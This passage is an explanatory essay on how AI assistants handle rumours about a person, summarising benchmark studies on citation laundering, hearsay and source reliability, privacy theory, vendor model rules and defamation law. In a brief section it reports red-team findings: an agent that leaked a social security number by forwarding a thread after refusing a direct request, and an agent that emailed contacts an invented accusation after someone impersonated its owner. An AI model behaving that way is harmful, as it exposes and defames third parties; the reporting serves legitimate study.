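Suppose that Sam saw the invoices himself, and that Priya and Anna each relay his account. Priya's report alone has a ratio of 3.2. Anna's report raises the ratio to 3.9 because it makes it more likely that Sam said this. The ratio can't exceed 4, the ratio for Sam's own statement, however many colleagues repeat him. An assistant that treated Priya and Anna as independent would multiply 3.2 by 3.2 and put the chance of guilt at 35% instead of the correct 17%.

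### Whether models trace reports to their origin

Jiao and colleagues built LaunderBench to test whether models make this mistake with web pages. Each of its 100 main scenarios gives a model five pages about an invented subject, then asks it a question about the subject and how well established the answer is. The pages show which other pages they cite, and all of them ultimately rely on one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum guess, an unsourced wiki edit or a piece of satire.

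One scenario concerns the melting point of Karneth bronze, an invented alloy. Four authoritative-looking pages give 924 °C, but their only source is one hobbyist's blog. The hobbyist melts scraps in a garage, never got a clean thermometer reading and calls the figure a hunch. GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was well established because multiple sources documented it. Jiao and colleagues call this error citation laundering, which is a form of upgrading.

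A model could avoid the error by doubting everything, so 96 of the scenarios have a matched control in which at least two independent primary records support the claim. For the bronze, these are a laboratory's calorimetry report and a certified registry entry. A good model should accept the claim in the control but not accept it when it originated only from a hunch.

The table gives the results for all twelve models. Its last two columns come from a separate test with neutrally worded pages.

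| Model | Weak origin stated as fact (of 100) | Controls accepted | Neutral pages, one origin: accepted (of 100) | Neutral pages, two origins: accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100% | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100% | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100% | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97% | 76 | 69 |
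| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100% | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100% | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100% | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96% | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79% | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92% | 0 | 50 |

In the main test, seven models upgraded between 29% and 96% of the weak claims, while the other five upgraded at most 5% and still accepted most of the controls. Sonnet was the most cautious with the controls. It objected in 13 cases that the pages had placeholder web addresses, but it accepted 94 of the 96 when the prompt only asked for an answer. All twelve models could use a warning supplied by someone else. When one page carried an editor's note saying the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, no model upgraded more than 4 of 100 claims.

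A second model judged whether each answer presented the claim as established. Stronger judge models agreed with it on about 98% of these decisions. Human annotators who didn't know which model wrote each answer agreed with it on all 72 answers that both labelled.

#### Changing only the citations

The hobbyist admits to guessing, so a model could reject the bronze figure from his page alone, without following any citations. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page has the same neutral style. The versions in each pair differ only in where two citations point, so that the pages lead back to a single origin in one version and to two in the other.

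GPT-5.5 accepted 4 claims that had one origin and 93 that had two. o3 and Opus also responded strongly to the change. The other nine models each changed their answers in fewer than half of the pairs. Haiku and Sonnet, which had done very well in the main test, accepted most of the claims with a single origin. Their earlier caution came from reading the origin's own admission of weakness. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested separately, accepted 18 claims with one origin and 99 with two, so the ability to distinguish one origin from two isn't confined to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

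Jiao and colleagues then added a sentence to the origin pages saying that the figure was the author's personal guess. After that, no model accepted more than 4 of 100 claims in either version, even with two origins.

The neutral pages are a better guide to what would happen in Jo's office, because colleagues who repeat Sam's story are unlikely to add that it began as a guess. The assistant can find the common origin of their messages only by comparing them. Most of the models either didn't make that comparison or didn't use it when answering.

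### Recognising a weak source without saying so

Like GPT-4o, other models could identify a weak origin when asked directly but still stated some of the claims as fact. Jiao and colleagues tested o4-mini as an additional model, and it labelled the origin correctly in all 100 scenarios with a weak origin but stated 32 of the claims as fact in ordinary answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash also labelled all 100 correctly and stated 29 as fact.

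A model asked to classify the sources has to work out where the claim came from, but it can answer a question about a melting point by copying the number that most pages give. Agreement between pages then looks like a reason for confidence. Among the six models that upgraded most often, 79% of the upgraded answers cited agreement between several sources.

Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini progressively more of the analysis on a subset of 30 scenarios. With a full list of which page cited which, it still upgraded 22 claims. It upgraded 6 when given the origins, 4 when given its own written diagnosis, and none when given the finished verdict on the type of source. So even a complete citation list didn't help much until someone had drawn the conclusion from it.

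Asking the models to reason step by step before answering helped only a little. GPT-4o-mini still upgraded 89% of the claims, and GPT-4.1-mini upgraded 63%. Instructing GPT-4.1-mini to trace the citations removed the problem on the 30 scenarios. A builder should therefore ask the model to identify who first established the claim, because a general request to think carefully may produce a longer argument that still relies on repetition.

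Models can show the same weakness when asked to count sources. Thirteen models had to count the independent primary sources that supported a claim. Every model was right in at least 25 of 30 cases when there was exactly one such source, but GPT-4o-mini was right in only 3 of 30 when there were none. In 14 cases it counted the anonymous origin as a primary source, and in 13 it counted a page that confidently repeated the claim.

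### Passing the verdict to another model

GPT-4o's correct judgement was usually lost when it passed on only a prose summary. In the next experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 read the pages once and wrote a briefing with a short provenance record. It noted in the record whether the claim rested on independent primary sources, a single unverified origin or circular reporting, and whether anyone had verified it. Four cheaper OpenAI models then answered the question using the briefing and the record, without seeing the pages.

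Together the four models upgraded none of 400 weak claims and accepted all 384 controls. The result was the same when software wrote the record as one fixed English sentence instead of labelled data. This is compatible with Kwon's finding that labels help a claim's status survive shortening, because the record wasn't shortened here. When Opus put the warning into ordinary prose, the models still upgraded none of the weak claims but accepted only 344 of the 384 controls. Opus had sometimes added doubts about more than independence.

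The receiving models followed wrong verdicts just as readily. When GPT-4.1-mini prepared the records, it mislabelled 41 of the 100 weak scenarios as having independent sources. The four receiving models stated the claim as fact in 159 of the 164 answers based on those wrong records, and in none of the 236 based on correct ones. In Marek's case, one record that wrongly listed three colleagues as independent accusers could mislead every agent that read it.

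Which model writes the record therefore matters a great deal. Nine of 20 candidates labelled every weak scenario and every control correctly. Some of the nine were cheap models, and records from one of them, GPT-5-mini, also led to no upgrades in 400 answers. Mistral-7B caught all 100 weak origins too, but only because it called almost everything weak, including 95 of the 96 controls.

A perfect score on these scenarios isn't enough to qualify a model for office messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the nine models with a perfect score, but on the neutral pages with a single origin, it got both the origin and the count right in only 17 of 100 cases. One answer described two linked registry entries as "a chain of independent sources".

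The record also had no option for a claim that others repeat from one real source, which would be the right label if Sam had seen the invoices. Jiao and colleagues have since added a field for the number of independent sources. For the three messages about Marek, that field should read "0 established" because all three trace back to Sam, who was repeating somebody else.

### What the test leaves out

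LaunderBench uses invented subjects so that models can't answer from memory. Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real cases in which a false or unsupported claim had spread by copying, including the Wikipedia hoax that credited Alan MacMasters with inventing the toaster. Given only pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Opus presented one. When the researchers added a page explaining where each claim came from, GPT-4o-mini presented one as established and Opus presented none.

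In ten of those cases, they added the old Wikipedia edit in which the unsourced claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still presented seven claims as established, and treated the edit as one more source that agreed. Opus presented none as established, although in three cases it had already recalled that the claim was false when it was given only the repetitions. Twenty hand-picked cases can't show how common the problem is on the web.

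Every page in the main test shows what it cites, but office messages often don't. A colleague may write "Marek pads his invoices" without mentioning Sam, and the assistant would have to guess the connection from dates, similar wording or who talks to whom. In a small pilot with 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini upgraded 2 claims when it could see an original source that expressed doubt, and 23 when it could see only the confident repetitions. Haiku upgraded none in the first case and 5 in the second. The assistant therefore needs to retrieve the earliest message it can find, even if later ones match Jo's question better.

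Each handoff carried a single claim, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a briefing covers ten contractors. The exact error rates also depended on which model wrote the scenarios. The five OpenAI and Google models that upgraded claims did so less often on sets written by o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro than on the main set, which Opus wrote. They still upgraded at least a sixth of the claims in each of those sets, while the five most careful models upgraded none. The figures for the two open Qwen models varied much more. Jiao and colleagues collected their data in June and July 2026, before the release of the newest models.

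### Conclusions that no source stated

An assistant can also produce a false accusation that no source made, by combining true statements. Suppose one message says that a client ended Marek's contract, and another says that the client was checking its suppliers' invoices. The assistant might conclude that the client dropped him over his invoices, although neither message says so.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) used 1,090 rumours from six news events discussed on Twitter. They gave models sets of true statements chosen to suggest a rumour without establishing it. The models first reported their own interpretation of the statements, then judged whether the statements supported the rumour. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumours.

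In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, though the posts didn't give the order of deaths. In another case, posts about a siege in a Sydney café included a count of 13 people, which a model took as the number of hostages.

Agreement between several runs did little to prevent models from accepting rumours. Hu and colleagues ran each model five times and took a majority vote, which accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model that could read both the original posts and the five reports accepted 58% to 70%. All five runs used the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence about the event.

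As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose checking whether any single post would establish the claim if that post were accurate. If the posts strongly promote a claim but none would establish it, the system warns the model, which may answer "uncertain". In their airport example, posts about delays and stranded passengers make a closure plausible, but a post quoting the official notice would establish it.

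The warnings and the extra option raised accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models. Because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, a system that accepted nothing would have scored 66%, which makes the results less impressive than they look. The models scored between 68% and 77% when fictional names replaced the real ones, and lower with the real names. The check also found direct support for only 39% of the true claims. It can't recognise a conclusion that follows from several posts together, so a warning is a better reason to look for further evidence than to reject the claim.

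In Marek's case, the assistant itself linked the ended contract to the invoice checks, so the record should list no source for that link.

### How much models discount hearsay

People usually give less weight to a claim introduced with "someone said" than to one they have learned for themselves. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured whether models do the same. Each item described a scene from a photograph and asked for the probability of a further statement about it. The model answered once with only the description and once, in a separate conversation, with an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. That sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

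With the "learned" wording, average probabilities moved by 16 to 29 percentage points in the expected direction across 15 combinations of models and settings. With "someone said", they moved by 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's average moved by 25.3 points with "learned" and 19.9 with "someone said". The averages for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B did not reliably move less with "someone said".

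Jhang's data show only which way a probability should move, not whether GPT-6.1 Sol's discount is too small. For a rough comparison, one extra step in the chain example reduced the change in Marek's probability by about a quarter, from about 12 points to 9, while GPT-6.1 Sol's discount was about a fifth. But the example assumes that the speaker heard a witness and usually repeats people faithfully. "Someone said" doesn't establish either, so a larger discount may be justified.

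Adding "someone said" also made answers more likely to move the wrong way in all seven combinations for which Jhang compares the rates. The rate of these reversals rose from 9% to 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16% to 22% for OLMo-2, a small open model. One scene showed two college football players. Given the new information that the players were all 10 years old, one version of Gemma lowered its probability for the test statement from 80% to 0%. With "someone said" added, the probability rose to 100%.

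Jhang suggests that the phrase may imply that the speaker doubts the claim, or may shift the model's attention from the claim to the fact that somebody said it. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet. The study used only one phrase for hearsay, and its "learned" phrase implies that the information is true. It didn't compare an anonymous speaker with a named one such as Sam.

Models are also swayed by phrasing that has little to do with evidence. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 open models false statements such as "London is the capital of France", phrased in 19 ways. They counted a model as persuaded if it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one. Appeals to authority were among the most persuasive forms, but so were commands ("Remember that…"), formal language and the tone people use with small children. Reports of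 another person's belief and weak wording such as "might be" were among the least persuasive.

Telling an assistant to remember a claim is not evidence that the claim is true. If Priya had typed "Remember that Marek pads his invoices", the assistant should give this no more weight than "Marek pads his invoices". The study used facts that models could already have learned, and false statements swayed larger models and those trained to follow instructions less. An assistant has no such background information about Marek, so the results may understate how much phrasing sways models on claims about private individuals.

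### Using what is known about a source

Sam's track record should affect how much weight his report gets. Suppose his claims about contractors have proved right seven times in eight, and that he is equally reliable about the guilty and the innocent. His report then has a ratio of 7 and raises Marek's chance of guilt from 5% to 27%. If he has been right only four times in eight, his report has a ratio of 1 and the chance stays at 5%.

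Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models with these two records. Two sources disagreed about an invented situation. One had been correct in seven of eight reports and the other in four of eight. In separate requests, each model said which source had the better record and which account it supported. The researchers then swapped the records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

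Several models identified the better source almost every time but differed widely in how much this affected their choices. Swapping the sources' records changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, Kimi-K2.6's by 88, Grok 4.3's by 73 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 33. GPT-5.4's changed by only 6 points and Qwen3.8-27B's by none. Zhang and colleagues don't treat any answer as correct when the evidence conflicts. But if the two accounts were equally likely to begin with and nothing else favoured either, choosing the source with the better record every time, as GPT-6 Sol did, gives the best chance of being right.

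The same study tested whether models distinguish repetition from independent evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed choices by 2 points, and adding a second speaker with the same report changed them by 6. Replacing the shared origin with two separate ones changed them by 59. The same replacement changed choices by 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. But when the evidence was arranged differently, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by less than 1 point. A model that takes independence into account in one set of messages may therefore ignore it in another.

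The order of the text also strongly affected some models' choices, though order is not evidence of reliability. Reordering the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, even though the times of the events stayed the same. A builder can check for this by showing the assistant the same messages about Marek in several orders.

Jhang's review of earlier research describes two further studies from 2026. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals and social media, but this preference reversed when the less credible source's claim appeared several times. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. Zhang's models recognised reliability much better, but they had each source's record,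 which is much more information than an assistant has if it knows only Sam's name and job title.

#### Adding a rule for weighing evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models use the records they had recognised. The researchers first restated the relevant facts, then organised them by source, and finally added a general rule for weighing evidence. The table shows how much swapping the two sources' records changed each model's choices, in percentage points.

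| What the model received | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| The relevant facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts organised by source | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts and the weighting rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped, and the rule helped much more. Organising the facts made little difference to how either model used the track records, but it made both respond more to whether reports had separate origins. So a well-organised record of Marek's accusers may have little effect unless the assistant also has instructions for using it.

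The third model, Qwen3.5-9B, is smaller, and its choices changed by less than 1 point when the records were swapped, whatever it was given. The rule made it more sensitive to whether reports shared an origin, raising that effect from 36 to 58 points. The same instruction changed different parts of the judgement even among three related models, so a builder who adds such a rule has to test how it affects the way the model weighs both track records and shared origins.

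## Deciding whether to pass the claim on

On the earlier figures, there is at most a 14% chance that Marek padded his invoices, given the three messages that trace back to Sam. When Jo asks about Marek, the assistant has to decide how much of the story to tell her.

### The choices

The assistant can relay the claim with its source, telling Jo that Priya heard it from Sam, who had only heard it from someone else. Jo then knows how weak the evidence is, but she may still remember the accusation after she has forgotten where it came from.

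The assistant can relay only a part that Jo can check. For example, it might tell her that Marek may have lost a client recently and suggest that she ask for a reference. But Jo may then imagine something worse than padded invoices. The assistant could instead leave out Marek's history and advise her to ask for references and a sample of past invoices. But if it gives that advice only about contractors it has heard rumours about, Jo will soon work out that the advice means there is a rumour.

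The assistant can ask the source for more detail, ideally when the message arrives, because Priya is there to answer and can say which client it was and who told Sam. Contacting her later would tell her that somebody is interested in Marek. Contacting Sam would also reveal that Priya had repeated his story.

The AI can suggest that Jo speak to Priya, the source of the claim, about Marek. Priya then decides what to say, and Jo can question her. However, Jo learns from the suggestion that there is something to ask about, and Priya may not want to discuss it with a manager.

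Finally, the assistant can withhold the claim. But if it holds three messages about Marek, it can't truthfully tell Jo that it has heard nothing, and saying "I can't share that" reveals that there is something to share. The firm can avoid both problems with a standing rule that the assistant answers questions about contractors only from contracts, invoices and formal references, and tells everyone so. Jo then gets the same kind of answer whether or not a rumour exists. The drawback is that the assistant also withholds rumours that are true.

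### What the recipient can do with the claim

Relaying the claim helps Jo only if it leads her to do something sensible that she wouldn't have done anyway. Suppose a contractor who pads his invoices would cost the firm £10,000, and a thorough check that always catches him costs £1,000. Without the rumour, there is a 5% chance that Marek pads his invoices, so the expected loss from hiring him unchecked is £500, which is less than the check costs. With the rumour, the chance is 14% and the expected loss is £1,400, so the check is worth paying for.

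If the check cost only £200, Jo should check every contractor, with or without the rumour. If it cost £2,000, the rumour wouldn't be enough to justify it. So a weak rumour is useful only in a fairly narrow range of cases, and a firm that checks all its contractors has little reason to let its assistant circulate rumours about them.

Jo may also react too strongly. If she hears the rumour and hires somebody else without checking, there is at least an 86% chance that she has turned away an honest contractor, who will probably never know why. The assistant can reduce this risk by suggesting that she check the claim when it relays it, but it can't make her do so.

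The more serious an accusation is, the more harm can come from ignoring it if it is true or spreading it if it is false. If colleagues had heard that Marek leaves scaffolding unsafe, ignoring a true warning could lead to a death, and spreading a false one could end his business. The seriousness of the claim is therefore a good reason to get it quickly to someone who can inspect the scaffolding, rather than to stay silent or tell many people.

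The source's motive affects how strong the claim is as evidence. The witness in the earlier example was four times as likely to accuse a guilty contractor as an innocent one. A rival who wants Marek's contract might accuse 80% of guilty contractors but also 60% of innocent ones. That makes the rival only 1.3 times as likely to accuse a guilty contractor, so even a first-hand report raises the chance of guilt only from 5% to 7%. But the assistant seldom knows anyone's motive, and a guess that Sam is jealous would be another unverified claim about an absent person. It can tell Jo a relevant fact, such as that Sam recommended another contractor for the same job, and let her draw her own conclusion.

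It also matters whether Marek can answer the claim. A bare denial would tell Jo little, since a guilty contractor would deny the story too. But Marek could show her the invoices or put her in touch with the client, and either would be better evidence than a fourth colleague repeating Sam's story. The AI has more reason to pass the claim on if Jo intends to ask Marek about it before she decides.

### Confidences and contextual integrity

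Priya may have told the assistant about Marek in confidence. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains why this matters in *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her view, called contextual integrity, information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. These norms depend on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or because the law requires it.

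Changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow of information unacceptable. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her symptoms with a specialist but not with her employer. The symptoms are the same in both conversations, so classifying them as "public" or "private" wouldn't capture the difference.

Priya chooses who hears a story when she repeats it to a friend at lunch, but if she types it to a shared assistant, anyone in the firm who asks the right question may hear it, perhaps months later. Offices have no settled norms for this yet. Nissenbaum favors existing norms by default, but accepts a new flow of information if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Warning a hiring manager about fraud might pass that test, but passing on gossip to entertain colleagues would not.

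Contextual integrity doesn't test whether information is true. A former client who sends Jo a reference full of lies may still follow every norm about who tells whom. The assistant therefore has to consider the evidence separately.

If Priya asked the assistant not to name Sam, it can still give Jo most of what she needs to judge the claim. It can tell her that three colleagues have repeated the story and that they all heard it from the same person, who was repeating someone else. Jo loses the chance to question Sam, and in a small team she may guess who he is. If there is time, the assistant could ask Priya whether Sam would agree to be named.

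An assistant can also break a confidence by forwarding too much. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts and invited twenty researchers to try to make the agents misbehave. One agent refused a direct request for a social security number, but disclosed it when a researcher asked the agent to forward the whole email thread. An earlier section recommended opening Priya's original message before answering, but that is no reason to send the message to Jo.

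### Three versions of Marek's case

#### Jo is about to hire him

Jo plans to give Marek a six-month contract and asks whether there is anything she should know. The claim concerns exactly the conduct she will be paying for, she can check it, and Marek can answer it. Unless the firm checks every new contractor anyway, the assistant should relay the claim with its source and suggest a check:

"Priya said Sam had heard that a client dropped Marek for padding invoices. Two other colleagues have repeated the story, but both heard it from Sam. None of them claims to have seen the invoices. You could ask Marek for references from his recent clients before you decide."

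The main objection to passing the claim on is that Jo may drop Marek to save herself the trouble of checking it. If she doesn't have to decide for a week, the assistant could first ask Priya which client it was. Jo could call a named client, but if nobody can name one, the assistant has more reason to withhold the story. On the other hand, if the assistant stays silent and Marek does pad his invoices, Jo will reasonably ask why it kept three messages from her.

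#### Jo is merely curious

Jo isn't hiring a contractor but asks the assistant what people say about Marek. The assistant should withhold the claim, because it wouldn't help her decide anything and could still harm Marek. She may repeat the story, or half remember it next year when she needs a contractor and is unlikely to ask Marek about it.

It is hard to tell this case from the last one. OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an article about its published rules for its models, notes that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with an answer. The assistant can ask Jo whether she is considering Marek for a job, though staff may learn that saying yes gets them the gossip. A firm could instead let the assistant look for an open contract request in Jo's name, but that would sometimes block a manager who is only starting to plan.

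#### The claim concerns his health

Suppose Priya had written that Sam heard Marek was taking medication for depression, and Jo is still about to hire him. The assistant should not tell Jo, even though Jo has a decision to make. Whoever first learnt of the medication, perhaps a friend or a pharmacist, was almost certainly not meant to share it with Marek's future clients.

Proof that Marek had padded invoices would strengthen the case for telling Jo, but proof that he takes medication would only make the disclosure more intrusive. He also can't answer the medication claim without revealing more about his health. The assistant shouldn't reply that it can't discuss Marek's medical condition, because that would suggest he has one. Ideally, it would never have stored the remark.

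Safety can be an exception. If colleagues have heard that a crane operator suffers blackouts, the firm needs to know whether he can work safely. It can find out by requiring medical clearance from every crane operator, with the doctor reporting only "fit" or "unfit". If the operator is already at the controls, even a weak report may justify telling the site manager at once, because stopping the crane for an hour does little harm compared with an accident.

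### What warnings do for a group

Relaying a claim can help Jo make a better decision. It can also deter bad conduct, because people who expect others to hear about their behavior have a reason to behave well. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether gossip has this effect on AI agents.

The main experiment used a donation game. In each round, one agent could give up an amount *c* so that another agent gained a larger amount *b*. The donor became a recipient in the next round. No pair met twice, so no agent could directly return a favour or punish a refusal.

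Suppose agents donate only to others who have never refused. An agent that donates then gives up *c* now and gains *b* in the next round. If it values the next round at a fraction γ of the current one, donating is worthwhile when γ*b* is at least *c*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 4, for example, the agent must value the next round at least a quarter as much as this one. But selfish agents have a reason to donate only if future partners will know who has refused. They also have no reason to donate if everyone knows which round is the last, because nobody has a reputation to protect in that round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

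In the gossip condition, each recipient posted a public message about the donor, and agents could read the earlier messages before deciding whether to donate. The table shows how often agents donated when the game had no fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
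| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip increased cooperation for all eight models, although the three lowest results varied a good deal over only five runs and the models are now old. Replacing the written messages with a bare 1 or 0 made cooperation fall sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than with written messages. By analogy, a red flag beside Marek's name would be a poor substitute for an account of what somebody reported.

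Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers who never donated, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped donating to the attackers. This is good evidence that the group can survive some lying, but weaker evidence about individuals, since the ordinary agents' average could still be higher even if one of them lost donations because of a false accusation.

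Conditions for useful gossip were also much better in the game than they are in Jo's office. Each message came from an agent that had just taken part in the event it described, and everyone could read the original. Priya's story is hearsay, and Jo has never worked with Marek, so she can't compare it with her own experience. The experiment supports letting a client who saw the invoices warn other clients, but gives little support for relaying what Sam heard. Zhu and colleagues warn that real reputation systems could enable defamation or unfairly exclude people, and they recommend ways to verify what participants share.

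Shapira and colleagues saw one agent give another a useful first-hand warning without being asked. A researcher had asked both agents to move a file, and only one agreed. The other warned it that the request looked like an attempt at manipulation, and they settled on a more cautious policy. Later, someone impersonated an agent's owner, and the agent emailed its contacts a damaging, invented accusation about a named person.

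### Whether anyone objects

A false accusation does less harm if listeners question it. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) looked at how often this happens on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans can only watch, compared with PTT, a large Taiwanese discussion forum used by people. The study counted a post as gossip if it passed judgement on a specific person or agent who was not part of the conversation.

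Agents on Moltbook gossiped less than people on PTT. In random samples of 1,500 posts from each site, 2.5% of the Moltbook posts contained gossip, compared with 35.4% of the PTT posts. Excluding gossip about human celebrities lowers these figures to 2.3% and 13.8%. More than half of the Moltbook sample consisted of automated posts about crypto tokens, and excluding those as well raises its figure to 5.3%. With celebrity gossip excluded, people therefore gossiped 2.6 to 6 times as much as agents, depending on whether the token posts are counted.

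But agents rarely disputed the gossip they did see. At least one reply challenged the original judgement in 65.1% of 169 human threads but only 21.3% of 61 agent threads. On both sites, the first reply usually agreed with the judgement. After a first sign of agreement, a challenge still followed in 55.3% of the human threads and 16.4% of the agent threads.

The shorter length of agent threads doesn't explain the gap. Among threads with at least three usable replies, 65.5% of the human ones and 27.8% of the agent ones contained a challenge. An AI model labelled the replies and disagreed with two human annotators fairly often. Hua and colleagues corrected for those disagreements in eight ways. Human threads were more likely to contain a challenge under every correction, but the estimates ranged from 1.5 to 3.6 times as likely.

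The reason for the difference is less clear. The sites use different languages, and people and agents gossiped about different things. Almost all the human gossip about peers came from a board about relationships, where posters described what their partners had done. Agents mostly judged other agents, and 36.8% of their gossip about peers rested on a quotation or a document such as a log, compared with 8.7% for people. A log may leave less to argue about, but another third of the agents' gossip about peers gave no source.

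Someone pressed for details or names in 8.3% of the human threads and in only one agent thread. If Jo's assistant passes the story about Marek to a scheduling agent and a purchasing agent, it shouldn't expect either to ask who saw the invoices, and it shouldn't treat their silence as agreement that the story is sound. This is a reason to be stricter about relaying accusations to other agents than to Jo, who can at least ask Priya in person.

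### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version lists sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person among the mistakes an assistant can make (OpenAI, 2025). It suggests precautions such as expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter if Jo asks why Marek padded his invoices, since her question assumes that he did.

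The strictest relevant rule is that models must not respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. Neither users nor the businesses that build on the models can override this rule, so Jo couldn't get Marek's medical history by explaining that she is a manager. OpenAI adds that what counts as private depends partly on context, which fits Nissenbaum's account. Its examples include details such as phone numbers, home addresses and credit cards but no accusations, so the rule doesn't settle whether a rumour about Marek's invoices is "sensitive".

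Truthfulness, by contrast, is a default that users and developers can override only with an explicit instruction, according to OpenAI. If the firm's instructions merely suggest discretion about contractors, the assistant may decline to discuss Marek, but it is not allowed to tell Jo that nobody has mentioned him.

To protect models from hidden commands, OpenAI tells them to treat any instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool output as information with no authority. Unfortunately, this also applies to requests for confidentiality. When Jo asks about Marek, Priya's old message reaches the assistant as the output of a memory search, so the assistant is not bound by a line in it such as "Warn everyone about Marek" or "Do not tell Jo that this came from Sam". It can still take Priya's wishes into account. A firm that wants to be surer that confidences are kept can instruct the assistant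 to obey any limits recorded with a claim, since OpenAI allows developers to give such text authority.

This rule concerns who may give the assistant orders. It doesn't cover whether a statement in a document is true, or whether the assistant may repeat it without naming the source. An assistant could ignore every hidden command in its files and still tell Jo, as fact, that Marek pads his invoices.

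OpenAI also asks models to consider the likely preferences of third parties when interpreting instructions, and to avoid disrupting people who aren't users. In one example, the assistant may advise a user who is having difficulties with a peer, but must never message the peer on its own initiative. By the same reasoning, it should get Jo's approval before contacting Marek for his side of the story. Models must also obey applicable law. This would include defamation law, though the rule doesn't mention it. They may not take it upon themselves to enforce law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

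Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It asks Claude to share relevant information by default, unless other considerations, such as risks to third parties, outweigh this. Claude should also be open about how confident it is and avoid creating false impressions through selective framing. Telling Jo that "a client dropped Marek for padding invoices" would fail both requirements. Like OpenAI, Anthropic tells its models to treat instructions in documents and tool output as information. The constitution also asks Claude to show decency and care towards people it isn't working for, and to weigh privacy against other values. It gives no specific procedure for relaying one person's accusation against another.

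A written duty to consider third parties may not change much in practice. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested had no reliable way to track whom they served and whom their actions affected. They tended to satisfy whoever spoke to them most urgently, recently or forcefully, and Marek never speaks to the assistant. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its rules.

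The rules described here also do not settle when a shared assistant may tell one employee what another has told it, or whether the person being discussed should get a chance to reply. OpenAI points out that its rules describe the model and not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory. Priya's firm therefore has to write its own policy. It might allow the assistant to relay an accusation about a contractor's work only to someone deciding whether to hire or pay that contractor, and only if it also gives the source and suggests a way to check the claim. The firm should tell staff about the policy before they confide in the assistant, so that Priya knows who may hear her story.

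## What the law says about repeating a false claim

Suppose the assistant tells Jo what Priya said about Marek, with the source and every caveat, and Jo hires somebody else. The claim that Marek padded invoices is false, so he sues for defamation, the legal wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. He can sue the firm that runs the assistant, and perhaps the company that developed it, but not the assistant. In England and the United States, the firm does not have a defence merely because the assistant accurately reported that Priya said Sam had heard the story.

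### The repetition rule

Someone who repeats a defamatory claim is generally liable as if they had made it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, gives this rule in section 578, and English courts apply it too. In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), Lord Devlin explained that a speaker can't escape liability by adding "I have been told that" and then proving that somebody told them. For example, if a firm repeats a claim that a man named Marek padded his invoices and uses truth as its defence, it has to prove that he padded them.

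Without the rule, everyone who spread a rumour could blame the person before them, and Marek would have to trace the story back through Priya and Sam to someone whose name nobody recorded.

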